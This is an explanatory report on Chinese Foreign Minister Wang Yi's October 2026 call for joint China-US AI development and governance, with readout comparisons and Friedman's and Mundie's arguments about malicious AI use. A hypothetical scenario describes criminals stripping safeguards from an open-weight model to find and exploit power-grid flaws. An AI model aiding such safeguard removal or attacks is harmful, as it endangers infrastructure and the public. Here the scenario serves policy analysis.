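# Wang Yi's October 2026 Call for China and the United States to Develop and Govern AI Together

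## Who met in Xiong'an, and how did relations stand?

On Friday 23 October 2026, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, met two Americans in Xiong'an, a new city that the Chinese government is building in Hebei province, south-west of Beijing. They were John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board of trustees, and Thomas Friedman, a columnist for *The New York Times*. Both had come for the Global Governance Forum, a conference on reforming international institutions that opened that day. Wang told them that China and the United States should develop and govern artificial intelligence (AI) together, keep it under human control and discuss global rules for it, according to *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), an English-language report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

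Wang is foreign minister, but his more important post is in the Communist Party, which directs the state. He sits on the Political Bureau (Politburo) of the party's Central Committee, one tier below the handful of men who lead the party. He also had first-hand experience of dealings with the United States. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists him among those present when Xi received Trump in Beijing in May. Xi still sets policy towards the United States, so Wang's remarks are probably best taken as the government's line rather than his own idea.

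Thornton and Friedman hold no office in the American government. The Asia Society is a private non-profit organisation in New York promoting ties between Asia and the United States. Thornton, a former president of Goldman Sachs, also advises a yearly summit run by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, as Caixin's *王毅会见桑顿、弗里德曼* (2026) discloses. The two men could publish Wang's message or pass it to people they know in Washington, but they could not accept it on anyone's behalf or commit their government to anything.

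### The meetings of 2026

Relations had been bad quite recently. A tariff war broke out in the spring of 2025, and Xi and Trump halted it when they met in Busan, South Korea, that October. Wu (2026), in *Sino-US relations after Xi-Trump summit*, writing from Fudan University in Shanghai, calls what followed "tactical stability", a short and fragile truce. Then came a year with four planned meetings between the two presidents:

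- 13–15 May, Beijing. Trump paid a state visit, whose dates and programme Biegon, in *Wang Yi hails Xi-Trump talks as breakthrough in China-U.S. ties*, sets out. No American president had been to China for nine years.
- 23–25 September, Washington. Xi paid a state visit in return. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes a government dialogue on AI among the results.
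- 18–19 November, Shenzhen. China hosted the leaders' summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), and Xi and Trump met on the second day, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported.
- Mid-December, Miami. The United States is due to host the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. In September both presidents had said they intended to go to each other's summit.

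Both governments had reason to keep the tone friendly when Wang spoke, four weeks after the Washington visit and just under four weeks before Shenzhen.

It is harder to say how much the underlying relationship had changed. Wu thinks the May summit was arguably the most productive in a decade, but the ChinaTechNews.com report *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) found more pomp than substance in the September visit. Yu (2026), in *Between Beijing and Washington, how long can ‘constructive strategic stability’ last?*, describes a tentative truce in a relationship that remains fundamentally competitive, and explains the truce by what each government needs at home. Trump was worried about the cost of living and a war in the Middle East, while Xi wanted time to make China self-reliant in technology. If Yu is right, the calm of 2026 was real, but Beijing valued it partly as a chance to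 become less dependent on the United States.

### "Strategic stability" and the phrase built on it

Since May, both governments have described their relations with a term borrowed from nuclear strategy. Thornton and Friedman also used it in Xiong'an, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, *王毅会见美国亚洲协会董事会共同主席桑顿、《纽约时报》专栏作家弗里德曼* (Feng and Su, 2026). The official phrase means something rather different from the nuclear-strategy term, and the two are easy to confuse.

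In arms control, strategic stability is a condition in which neither of two rivals gains by striking first or is pushed into war by a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union settled on a narrow version in 1990, under which no country should have an incentive to launch a first nuclear strike (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, credits the first full account of the theory to Thomas Schelling's *Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose each of two states has missiles that could destroy the other's missiles before launch. In a crisis, a state that waits may be left with nothing to fire back with, so it has a reason to strike first. The other side can follow the same reasoning, which gives it a reason to strike even sooner, even if neither government wants war. Missiles on submarines reduce the incentive to strike first, since a state that can still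 retaliate after an attack can wait.

The same fear can also influence decisions over months or years. Acton gives the example of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who learned in early 1962 that American planners had examined a first strike the previous summer. This seems to be part of why he sent missiles to Cuba. Acton defines a relationship as stable if neither side sees a reason to change its nuclear posture out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. This definition covers both the quick danger and the slow one. Analysts can begin to test it by looking at which weapons would survive an attack, though Acton grants that their models leave out panic, bad advice and misreading.

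Diplomats have long used the term "strategic stability" more loosely. Acton cites a list of meanings by Edward Warner, an American arms-control official, that ranges from the nuclear sense to a general state of peaceful and harmonious relations. The "constructive relationship of strategic stability" that Xi and Trump adopted in May is close to the last of these.

Its wording began on the American side. Wong's *New York Times* report, *Donald Trump’s sharp turn on China*, traces it to Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, who spoke of a chance for "some strategic stability" after meeting Wang in Malaysia in the summer of 2025. The Pentagon's defence strategy of January 2026 also used the term, in its military sense, and CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* quotes a line from it about opening more channels between the two armed forces.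 When Rubio used the term again in February, he also applied it to trade, and National Herald's *Rubio says US-China ties at ‘strategic stability’, flags supply chain risks* reports him saying that both countries had decided against an all-out trade war. Two people with knowledge of the exchange told Wong that Chinese officials then proposed a more positive phrase. Wu, in Shanghai, likewise says that the Americans suggested "strategic stability" and the Chinese added "constructive". Since an American reporter and a Chinese scholar agree on this, it is probably right.

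The phrase may still have Chinese origins. The German Marshall Fund's *Beijing Wrote the Script* treats it as a new version of the "new model of major-power relations" that Xi proposed in 2012 and the Obama administration never accepted. Clarke (2026) classes it as a *tifa*, a fixed formula that the party's leader uses to set a line for officials to follow. This would explain why Chinese officials repeat it so faithfully.

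Chinese officials have also given the phrase much more content than the Americans have. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi told Trump on 14 May that it stands for cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences, and a peace that both sides can expect to last. It was to guide relations for three years and beyond, which covers the rest of Trump's term. Wang went further the next day in the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). He set a "bottom line" that both sides must abide by the three joint communiqués (the agreements of 1972, 1979 and 1982 on diplomatic relations and Taiwan) and respect each other's political system, core interests and right to development.

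The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from May describes the relationship in one sentence, which puts it "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity" without defining either term. By September, Xinhua's list had added respect, which had been central to Wang's bottom line, making the basis "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The White House's September *Fact Sheet* (2026) still had only "Fair and Reciprocal" in its title.

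Nuclear weapons are only a small part of it. Trump told reporters on the flight home in May that he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi, but Davenport (2026) notes in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* that Wang's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control. Davenport concludes that the phrase concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance. Tracking People's Daily's *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump* summarises several Chinese scholars who would extend it further, to technology and supply chains.

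In practice, the two meanings differ in what would count as a breach. In the arms-control sense, one side would have to gain a reason to shoot first, or to build up weapons for fear that the other will. Under the official phrase, a tariff, an arms sale to Taiwan or a new limit on chip exports might count. Nye, in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, suspects the phrase is meant to let China present any such American step as a broken promise. Nye also considers it a step down, because Chinese labels for the relationship used to emphasize partnership, as in the "constructive strategic partnership" of 1997. Wu is more hopeful and sees an improvement on the Cold War, when stability rested on each side's power to destroy the other.

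Liu's reading in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* fits the texts best. In Liu's account, the Americans wanted deals, the Chinese wanted rules of conduct and recognition as an equal, and "strategic stability" was vague enough for both. Liu adds that the trade board set up in May covers only "non-sensitive goods", which seems to exclude AI, advanced chips and export controls.

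### Why these two countries

A Chinese minister who wants AI governed well has an obvious reason to start with the United States, because rules binding only one of the two countries would not cover much of the most advanced work. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of the frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. Chinese companies are their nearest competitors and make the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, and which no government can recall after release.

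The advantage is more lopsided in chips. Developers train frontier models on very large numbers of specialised processors, and the American company Nvidia designs the leading ones. Export controls, government limits on selling goods or services abroad, have for some years kept the best of these from Chinese buyers, but Trump has relaxed them. Wong reported in June 2026 that the president had decided to let Nvidia sell powerful chips to Chinese companies, over objections from members of both parties. The Chinese government had not immediately approved the imports. Yu's point about self-reliance may explain the delay, since a country that wants its own chip industry may not want its companies buying from Nvidia.

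Chinese state media present the two countries as peers. Xinhua's *Turning vision into action for China-U.S. constructive strategic stability* (2026), a commentary published during Xi's visit to Washington, calls both leading nations in AI and urges them to combine their strengths instead of guarding against each other. It is reasonable to describe both countries that way. But the call to combine strengths is also Chinese policy, and it would be hard to follow while American export controls stayed in place.

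### What a readout is worth

Most of what the public knows about these meetings comes from readouts, which are summaries that a government or a state news agency publishes. One side writes each readout, and it is usually not a transcript. Officials also use readouts to cut off further questions. When reporters asked on 14 May whether Xi and Trump had discussed the Middle East, the Chinese spokesman confirmed an exchange of views and referred them to the Chinese readout for the rest (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 14, 2026*, 2026).

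On dates, places and names, readouts are generally dependable. They are also excellent evidence of what the government that wrote them wants people to believe it stands for. They are much weaker evidence of what the other side said or agreed to, and the May summit gives several examples:

- The White House announced that Trump and Xi had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. The Chinese readout had only an exchange of views on the Korean Peninsula, and PISM's *Donald Trump's Visit to China*, from a Polish foreign-policy institute, took a Chinese spokesman's later answer as an indirect denial.
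- Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries. The American fact sheet, Liu notes, left Taiwan out altogether.
- The White House announced an initial Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft. China's commerce ministry, according to reporting that Liu cites, gave no timelines, values or volumes for many of the arrangements and described key results as not yet final.

This happened in both directions. Mulrenan (2026), in *US presidency*, observed that each government referred to agreements which the other did not immediately confirm.

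The usual remedy is to compare the two readouts and trust what appears in both. The direct line for AI incidents that the presidents agreed on in September appears in both Xinhua's list and the White House account reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

The only readout of the Xiong'an meeting is China's. The American government had no representative there, and the remarks of Thornton and Friedman come from Chinese official summaries. Caixin is not a state news agency, but it credits its quotations of Wang to the foreign ministry's official account, so it is not an independent source. This hardly matters for Wang's position, which he plainly wanted published, but accounts of what the two Americans told him deserve more caution.

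## What did Wang Yi say, and how do the published accounts differ?

Wang's remarks on AI take up three sentences at the end of Xinhua's Chinese-language report, which went online at 21:14 on the day of the meeting. That report is the fullest account of the remarks. The English report leaves out some of them and translates other parts rather freely.

### The Chinese text

The AI passage opens with China's general position that AI should be inclusive, benefit everyone and develop "upward and towards good" (普惠包容、向上向善). Chinese officials routinely use this wording about AI, and it contains no commitments.

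The second sentence is about the two countries, and it has four parts:

- China and the United States are "first-tier" AI countries (第一梯队国家). The Chinese literally means "first echelon". It puts both countries in the top group without ranking them or ruling out other members, so "the two leading powers" would be too strong a paraphrase.
- They have "the ability and also the responsibility" (有能力也有责任) to do what follows.
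- They should jointly "develop well and manage well" the technology (共同发展好、管控好). Xinhua's English has "govern" for the second verb, *guankong*, but "manage" or "keep in check" is closer. Wang had used the same verb in September for handling disagreements between the two countries. The usual Chinese word for governance, *zhili*, also occurs in the readout, but only in passages about global governance.
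- AI's development must "always stay under human control and benefit the people" (始终受控于人、造福于民). Human control can refer to weapons, to the behaviour of AI systems or to where the technology as a whole is going, and Wang did not say which was meant.

In the third sentence, Wang said the two countries should "not only guard against risks but also cooperate" (不仅要防范风险，也要开展合作). He was evidently asking for more than talks about risks. This matters because an American government could be willing to discuss AI accidents with China and still not want to help China develop AI.

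They should also "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (共同商讨全球适用的规则标准). The verb, *shangtao*, means to talk something over, so Wang proposed a conversation and did not promise a result. Xinhua's English and Russian reports both translate it as "discuss", but its French report, *Le plus haut diplomate chinois appelle à des efforts conjoints sino-américains* (2026), has the two countries cooperating to "define together" the rules, which would be a much bigger step. The Chinese does not support that wording, which is probably just a translator's choice.

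Wang said the purpose of all this was "common prosperity" and "common security". His Chinese term for the first, *gongtong fanrong*, here means prosperity that countries share. Xi's campaign against inequality at home is also called "common prosperity" in English, but its Chinese name is different.

### Three versions of one meeting

Xinhua also published a shorter Chinese version, *王毅会见来华出席2026全球治理论坛（雄安）的客人* (Feng and Ren, 2026), which *The Beijing News* carried the next morning. It covers two of Wang's meetings with forum guests, first with the UN High Commissioner for Refugees and then with the two Americans. The reporter Feng Xinran has a byline on both Chinese versions, so the shorter one is presumably an abridgment of the longer one.

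| | Xinhua, full Chinese | Feng and Ren, short Chinese | Xinhua, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are "first-tier" AI countries | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ability and responsibility to develop and manage AI well | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human control, benefit to people | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guard against risks and also cooperate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discuss globally applicable rules and standards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
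| Visitors: malicious use of AI is the greatest risk to stability | Yes | No | No |
| Visitors: hope for more cooperation | On malicious use | On AI | On AI |
| Wang thanks the visitors for their work on relations | Yes | No | No |

The accounts differ most in what they report Thornton and Friedman as saying. In the full Chinese text, they say that stability is the core of the "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and that the greatest risk to it is malicious use of AI by people. They then hope for closer cooperation "on this issue" (在此问题上). The English report omits the sentence about malicious use and says they hoped for cooperation on AI in general.

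The accounts may differ because the Chinese government did not want foreign readers to think it shared the visitors' priorities. Or perhaps "first-tier" would have sounded boastful to developing countries, since a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, had said in June that AI was not the "exclusive domain of major countries" (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026).

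I don't need either guess to explain the cuts.

Ordinary shortening explains the omissions better than deliberate concealment does. Xinhua's English account of Wang's September briefing, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), omits the line that China and the United States are both major AI countries and the line about human control, though the Chinese text had both. It includes the presidents' agreement to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. The October English account includes human control but omits misuse, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of hiding either one. The full Chinese text had also been online, where any embassy could read it, for almost three hours before the English appeared.

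The French and Russian reports have the same gaps as the English one, but this adds little evidence because all three look like versions of a single abridged text.

The material Xinhua kept is somewhat better evidence. The sentence about rules is in every version, even the short Chinese one, which does not mention human control. Whoever cut the text seems to have considered the rules the main news.

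The meaning of the September report differs between its Chinese and English versions, which is more serious than a cut. In the English, both presidents point out that the two countries should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. The Chinese, which the Hong Kong newspaper *Wen Wei Po* printed at length, reads more naturally as Xi saying this to Trump. An English reader could easily conclude that Trump had endorsed a Chinese position with implications for export controls.

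### Was it a "call"?

The Chinese and English accounts also present the meeting in different orders. In the full Chinese readout, Wang first thanks the visitors and talks about global governance. The visitors then bring up AI, and Wang's remarks on AI come last, apparently in reply. The English report opens with those remarks, under a headline in which China's top diplomat "calls for" joint efforts. The Chinese headline mentions only that Wang met the two men, and the readout introduces his AI remarks with a plain "said" (说).

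If the Chinese account follows the order of the conversation, the Americans raised AI and Wang answered them. This is not certain, because officials do rearrange readouts, but it makes the remarks look less like a planned initiative than the English headline suggests. Chinese editors still singled out the AI passage. Half an hour after Xinhua's report, the financial newspaper *National Business Daily* ran a news flash containing only that passage from the meeting, and Caixin put the line about ability and responsibility in its headline.

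China's foreign ministry also published the remarks on its website. *王毅:中美有能力及責任共同發展和管控AI* (2026), in the *Hong Kong Economic Journal*, quotes the AI passage from that site, and the wording is almost identical to Xinhua's. Like Caixin, the newspaper was relaying the official text.

Neither Thornton nor Friedman seems to have published an account of the meeting, so the only accounts are Chinese. The views they attribute to the two Americans are at least plausible. A month earlier, China Daily's *Cooperation crucial to global AI governance* (2026) had summarised Friedman's argument that the two countries must work together on global guardrails for AI. This makes it believable that Friedman asked for cooperation, but it does not confirm the sentence about malicious use.

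### What no version contains

Wang did not mention chips or export controls in any of the published accounts. This is a large omission, because American limits on chip sales are the most obvious obstacle to developing AI together.

No version names a mechanism either. The two governments had agreed in May to launch an AI dialogue and in September, four weeks before Wang's remarks, to give it a formal framework. That dialogue would have been the natural place for the discussion Wang wanted, but he did not mention it. He also did not connect the AI rules to the United Nations or to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had helped to set up in July. No version includes a timetable, an invitation to a meeting, or a draft or example of a rule, or specifies whether the rules would bind governments, companies or both. Wang did not name a particular risk,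 so "guard against risks" could cover cyberattacks, accidents, AI escaping control or all of them.

The published remarks contain nothing that the American government could have accepted or refused. Some of this lack of detail is to be expected, since three sentences leave little room and a government is unlikely to present a draft agreement to a columnist and the co-chair of a private society. Wang may also have said things that the ministry chose not to publish. The gaps are therefore not evidence that China had no proposals.

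### What was new

Most of Wang's wording was standard. The closest match is his briefing of 26 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. In the text that *Wen Wei Po* printed, Xi tells Trump that China and the United States are both "major AI countries" (人工智能大国) with the ability and the responsibility to develop and manage AI well, and that AI must always stay under human control and benefit the people. Wang's October sentence is almost identical. He was repeating Xi, which explains why the phrasing is so polished for a reply to two visitors.

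One of the two small changes is the addition of "jointly" (共同), which is not in the September sentence. Without it, the sentence could mean that each country should look after its own AI. But another ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, had already said on 19 May that "two major AI powers" should work together on AI development and governance, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

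The other change is the term "first-tier". Chinese officials had not settled on a label for the two countries. Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, called them "globally leading" AI powers in a speech to American businesspeople on 17 June, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost. "First-tier" is perhaps a little more modest, since a tier can include other countries, but the wording alone doesn't support a strong conclusion.

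Wang also kept to the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, although the Trump administration had begun to say "super intelligence" instead. When a reporter asked about the change on 26 September, the foreign ministry replied that China respected the American wording, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong.

China had also called before for AI to be kept under control. On 15 September a reporter asked Guo about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI development. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he replied that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control. He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI globally.

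For the rules, however, the best comparison is the ministry's statement of 28 September. A reporter suggested to Guo that the new AI dialogue was closer to the model Washington favoured. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), which gives the question in full, the reporter also asked whether the dialogue marked a shift in China's stance and whether it could provide a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide.

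Guo did not answer yes or no to either part. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel and that the global system should be fair and equitable. Guo also said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue "and other channels", calling this an important pathway towards AI that is good for everyone and part of the constructive relationship of strategic stability. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), a report from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, likewise reports that global governance belonged mainly at the United Nations and that the talks with Washington were a useful addition.

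On 23 October Wang called for China and the United States to discuss AI rules that would apply to the whole world, and he did not mention the United Nations in that connection. China had called for international AI rules for years, but asking the United States to work them out with China was new. None of the statements from May to September described here gives the two countries that task.

This need not contradict what Guo said, because two governments can discuss rules between themselves and then take them to the United Nations, and the word *shangtao* allows for that. But a smaller country that had heard in June that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries could fairly ask when it would have a say. The emphasis did change, though one sentence in a readout is weak evidence that the policy did.

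## Why did Thornton and Friedman name malicious use of AI as the greatest risk to stability?

In Xinhua's Chinese report, Thornton and Friedman name malicious use of AI (its deliberate use to do harm) as the greatest risk to a stable relationship. They say China and the United States would provide the world with "an important public good" by cooperating against it. Wang had used the same phrase a moment earlier about Xi's proposals on global governance. Either the guests politely borrowed it from their host or an official added it to the summary.

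The argument itself is easy to recognise. Friedman had been publishing versions of it since early 2025, and it is probably mostly his.

### Two records on China

Thornton's involvement with China began through finance. After leaving Goldman Sachs, he taught at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, is named after him. Chinese officials have met him even when relations between the two countries were poor. In December 2022, Wang met him and demanded that the United States stop trying to contain and suppress China, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with Co-Chair of Board of Trustees of Asia Society* (2022). Thornton replied that the two countries should become strategic partners and offered to keep promoting trade and Americans' understanding of China.

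On 24 August 2026 Thornton was back in Beijing with a delegation that included Kevin Rudd, the Asia Society's president and a former Australian prime minister. They met Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu. The Chinese foreign ministry's readout, *Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with Co-Chair of Board of Trustees* (2026), describes the subject of the meeting only as China-US relations and cooperation "in various fields". Neither readout attributes any view on AI to Thornton. Rudd, at least, was following the AI talks. In October he told Chinese state television that the incident channel, the direct line agreed in September, was already running as far as he knew (CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, 2026).

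Friedman's record is much easier to trace because he writes for a living. In *What I learned most from my trip to China* (2024), he compared China and the United States to two elephants looking at each other through a straw. *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (Xiao, 2025), written from Tsinghua, recounts his argument in March 2025 that cooperation on AI could do for the world what Soviet-American nuclear arms control had done since the 1970s. He followed this with a much longer column later that year, and then a New York Times podcast, *Tom Friedman's A.I. Nightmare*, which described AI as a potential "nuclear bazooka". John Eger took up the podcast discussion a year later in the China Daily article of September 2026.

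Friedman published a new column of his own that same week, titled in Spanish translation *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* (2026) ("Controlling AI is now more important than the rivalry"). It opens with Trump's prediction from early 2020 that the coronavirus would vanish by April, and it urges Trump and Xi to act before a crisis forces them to act too late. *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China* (2026) appeared in November, a few weeks after Xiong'an, and predicts that in 2027 both countries will fully understand AI as an astonishing opportunity and an unprecedented threat.

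Much of the thinking in these columns comes from Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft whom Friedman calls a tutor on AI. Mundie wrote a book on AI with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, and he takes part in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, complains that Friedman has no second opinion and cannot judge Mundie's. This is a fair warning about relying on Mundie's authority. The post's list of Microsoft-era products that Mundie misjudged is less useful, because being wrong about interactive television doesn't make him wrong about cyberattacks.

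### The argument, premise by premise

The version closest to the Xiong'an remarks appeared a week before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. In that column, *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), Friedman asks the two countries to create guardrails against "the malign uses of A.I.", which is very nearly the phrase in the readout. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. AI gives small groups powers of attack that only governments used to have.
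2. Governments can deter one another from using such powers, but they cannot easily deter small groups.
3. The damage from a large attack would reach both countries, wherever it began.
4. Companies in the United States and China make the most capable models, so neither government can control the supply alone.
5. The two governments therefore have to work together, and first.

Friedman illustrates the first premise with two men in a cave who, with a laptop, the latest models and a satellite link, could attack any society's infrastructure (Oman Observer's *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR*, 2026). *Scaling Intelligence*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, likewise argues that a motivated individual with a frontier model can now do what once took an intelligence service. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited the release of their newest models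 because the models were so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first, but fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it. Zhang and a co-author argue in *The global AI threat has arrived* (2026) that people and organisations limit how quickly flaws are fixed. Security teams are small, and much business software rests on old systems. Updating all of it can take months or years, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

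The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is Mundie's. He told Friedman that China and the United States have for years stolen information from each other and planted malware in each other's networks. Each also knew that if it cut the power in the other's capital, the other could do the same. Mundie compares this to mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack and survive. A gang has no capital or power grid to lose, and a government may not know where to find it.

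On the third premise, Zhang argues that an attack on a major country's financial markets or infrastructure would have effects beyond its borders. NonZero Newsletter uses game theory to argue that because both countries can lose at once, one side's loss is not automatically the other's gain, and self-interest should push them to cooperate, as it should in a pandemic. The fourth premise has support from outside Friedman's circle. In *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, points out that a model that makes terrorists more capable is dangerous whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou.

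All of this is reasonable, but it shows only that the two countries have a common enemy. In his column, Friedman explicitly gives AI-armed attackers the role that the Soviet Union played when Nixon met Mao in 1972. A common enemy normally brings governments closer. For malicious use to be the greatest risk to the relationship, as Thornton and Friedman told Wang it was, it must be able to drive the two governments apart. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a government may blame its rival for something criminals did. Friedman warned in his 2025 column that hackers and terrorists would destabilise both countries long before the countries fought each other, but he was writing about disorder at home.

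### A blackout with the wrong suspect

Suppose a ransomware gang, criminals who lock up computers and demand money to release them, downloads a Chinese open-weight model. The gang strips out its safeguards and uses it to search for flaws in the control software of an American power company, running the operation from rented servers in several countries, including China. The model finds a flaw the company hasn't fixed, the attack spreads further than the gang intended, and several million people lose power in the middle of January.

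American investigators soon establish that the model is Chinese and that some of the traffic came from China. They also find old traces of Chinese state hackers in the same company's network. Together these facts look damning, but anyone can download the model and rent the servers, and the state hackers' malware would have been there with or without the gang.

Investigators would once also have used the skill of an attack as a clue to who was behind it. Suppose, using made-up figures, that governments used to be behind 95 of every 100 attacks good enough to black out a region. An investigator who always blamed a government would have been wrong five times in 100. If AI now allows gangs to mount as many such attacks as governments do, the same investigator would be wrong half the time, and may not notice for a while.

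The president then has to decide whether to retaliate while hospitals run on generators and officials warn that another region could lose power next. Waiting for better evidence risks that second blackout. The United States could retaliate quickly if Mundie is right that American malware is already inside Chinese networks. Beijing would then see an unprovoked attack on its own grid and have strong reason to retaliate. This resembles the fear of a first strike in the arms-control theory of strategic stability, except that a third party starts the crisis and neither government wanted one.

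Thieves could also use stolen access to an American model to drain accounts at a large Chinese bank, and Beijing could easily suspect American intelligence agencies of the theft.

The incident channel would at least let Washington ask Beijing whether it was responsible. But Beijing would deny it whether guilty or not, so Washington would learn very little from a denial alone. The denial would be much more credible if Chinese police also seized the rented servers, handed over the logs and arrested any gang members they could reach, because a guilty government would find all that difficult to fake. The channel is therefore only as useful as the police and technical work behind it, and Thornton and Friedman presumably had this sort of cooperation in mind.

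No cyberattack has yet started a war between major powers, and governments often take weeks or months to name a culprit. *Red Kraken*, a study of AI-driven cyber conflict by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends exercises that vary the warning time, the order of attacks, the cooperation of private companies and the risk of escalation. These seem the right things to vary. The blackout probably remains a crime if the power company shares its records within hours and no second attack is expected, but it could become much more serious if the company stays silent and more attacks are rumoured.

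### Mundie's referee inside the machine

Friedman and Mundie's 2025 proposal was far more ambitious than a hotline, and their argument for it began with trade. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Friedman expects that once AI is inside every car, pacemaker and artificial hip, Americans will distrust all Chinese products the way many officials distrust TikTok, and the Chinese will distrust American products equally. He joked to economists in Beijing that by 2030 the two countries might be selling each other only soybeans and soy sauce. They would have to build a shared way of trusting AI while competing over it.

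Mundie's answer is a "trust adjudicator", an independent layer inside every AI system that the participating countries build. It would work in this order:

1. The system is about to do something, either on a person's instruction or on its own initiative.
2. Before the system can act, the adjudicator examines the proposed action. The adjudicator is itself an AI, because Mundie thinks human regulators are much too slow for the job.
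3. It checks the action against written law. Both countries already outlaw theft, fraud and murder, so neither would have to adopt the other's legal code.
4. Where no law applies, it falls back on moral beliefs that most societies share, such as honesty and respect for human life. Mundie uses the Greek word *doxa* for these.
5. It lets the action through or blocks it.

Mundie and some colleagues began the fourth step by training a language model on 200 fables from two countries, roughly as a parent might teach a small child. Mundie thought the result was promising, though Friedman acknowledges that the experiment was small.

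The governments would set this up through three working groups, much as Washington and Moscow once set up arms control. One group would handle the technology, one law and regulation, and one diplomacy, including how to bring in other countries. Members would then form a "zone of trusted AI". Anyone who wanted to trade with them or connect to their systems would have to install the adjudicator too.

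The scheme makes some sense for artificial hips, but it would do little to stop the gang in the blackout example, which runs its own copy of the model and would remove the adjudicator along with the other safeguards. A gang also doesn't care about being shut out of a trade zone. An adjudicator might still help inside the power company's control system, by blocking any order to shut down the grid, no matter who sent it. But that would be an ordinary defence, which each country could install without asking the other.

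The legal filter also has problems. Friedman wants every AI to obey the law of the country where it operates, but two countries' laws can agree about murder and still disagree sharply about speech. The rule is clear enough for a car, but not for a message written in California and read in Shanghai. It is also hard to imagine either government putting a referee inside its own cyberweapons. Friedman concedes near the end of the column that the project may be impossible.

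By May 2026 Mundie was asking for much less. He wanted the two countries to control the distribution of models that are good at hacking and to build defences against them, "if only on this narrow issue". Friedman added that they should bring in seven companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta from the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance from China. This is a better plan for the danger that Friedman and Thornton described in Xiong'an, although control over distribution ends once somebody publishes a comparable model for anyone to download. It also relies less on trust. Wagman (2026) goes further in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work between governments that distrust each other.

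### Why not Taiwan, accidents or the governments themselves?

A Chinese official could have objected that the greatest risk is Taiwan. Econbrowser's *Trump in China* (2026) quotes Xi telling Trump in May that the two countries would "collide or even clash" if they handled it poorly. The worst outcome there is plainly worse than that of malicious AI use. A gang misusing AI might start a crisis, but Taiwan would give two nuclear-armed governments a reason to keep fighting.

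Thornton and Friedman could answer that they meant the danger the two governments control least. Beijing and Washington decide what happens over Taiwan and have had decades to learn each other's limits, but they don't control what a criminal gang does. If a gang caused a blackout during a Taiwan crisis, the blackout would also look much like the start of a war. This is a good answer, but it reduces malicious use to one of the likelier triggers of a conflict whose main cause lies elsewhere, and "greatest risk" is too strong a description of that.

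The claim also leaves out accidents, which can happen without a malicious person. In September 2026, CNN reported a case that CCTV retold to Chinese viewers. American forces were preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying nuclear material. An officer checked again and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* lists other dangers of this type, including a conflict that military AI sets off by mistake and a market crash caused by automated trading.

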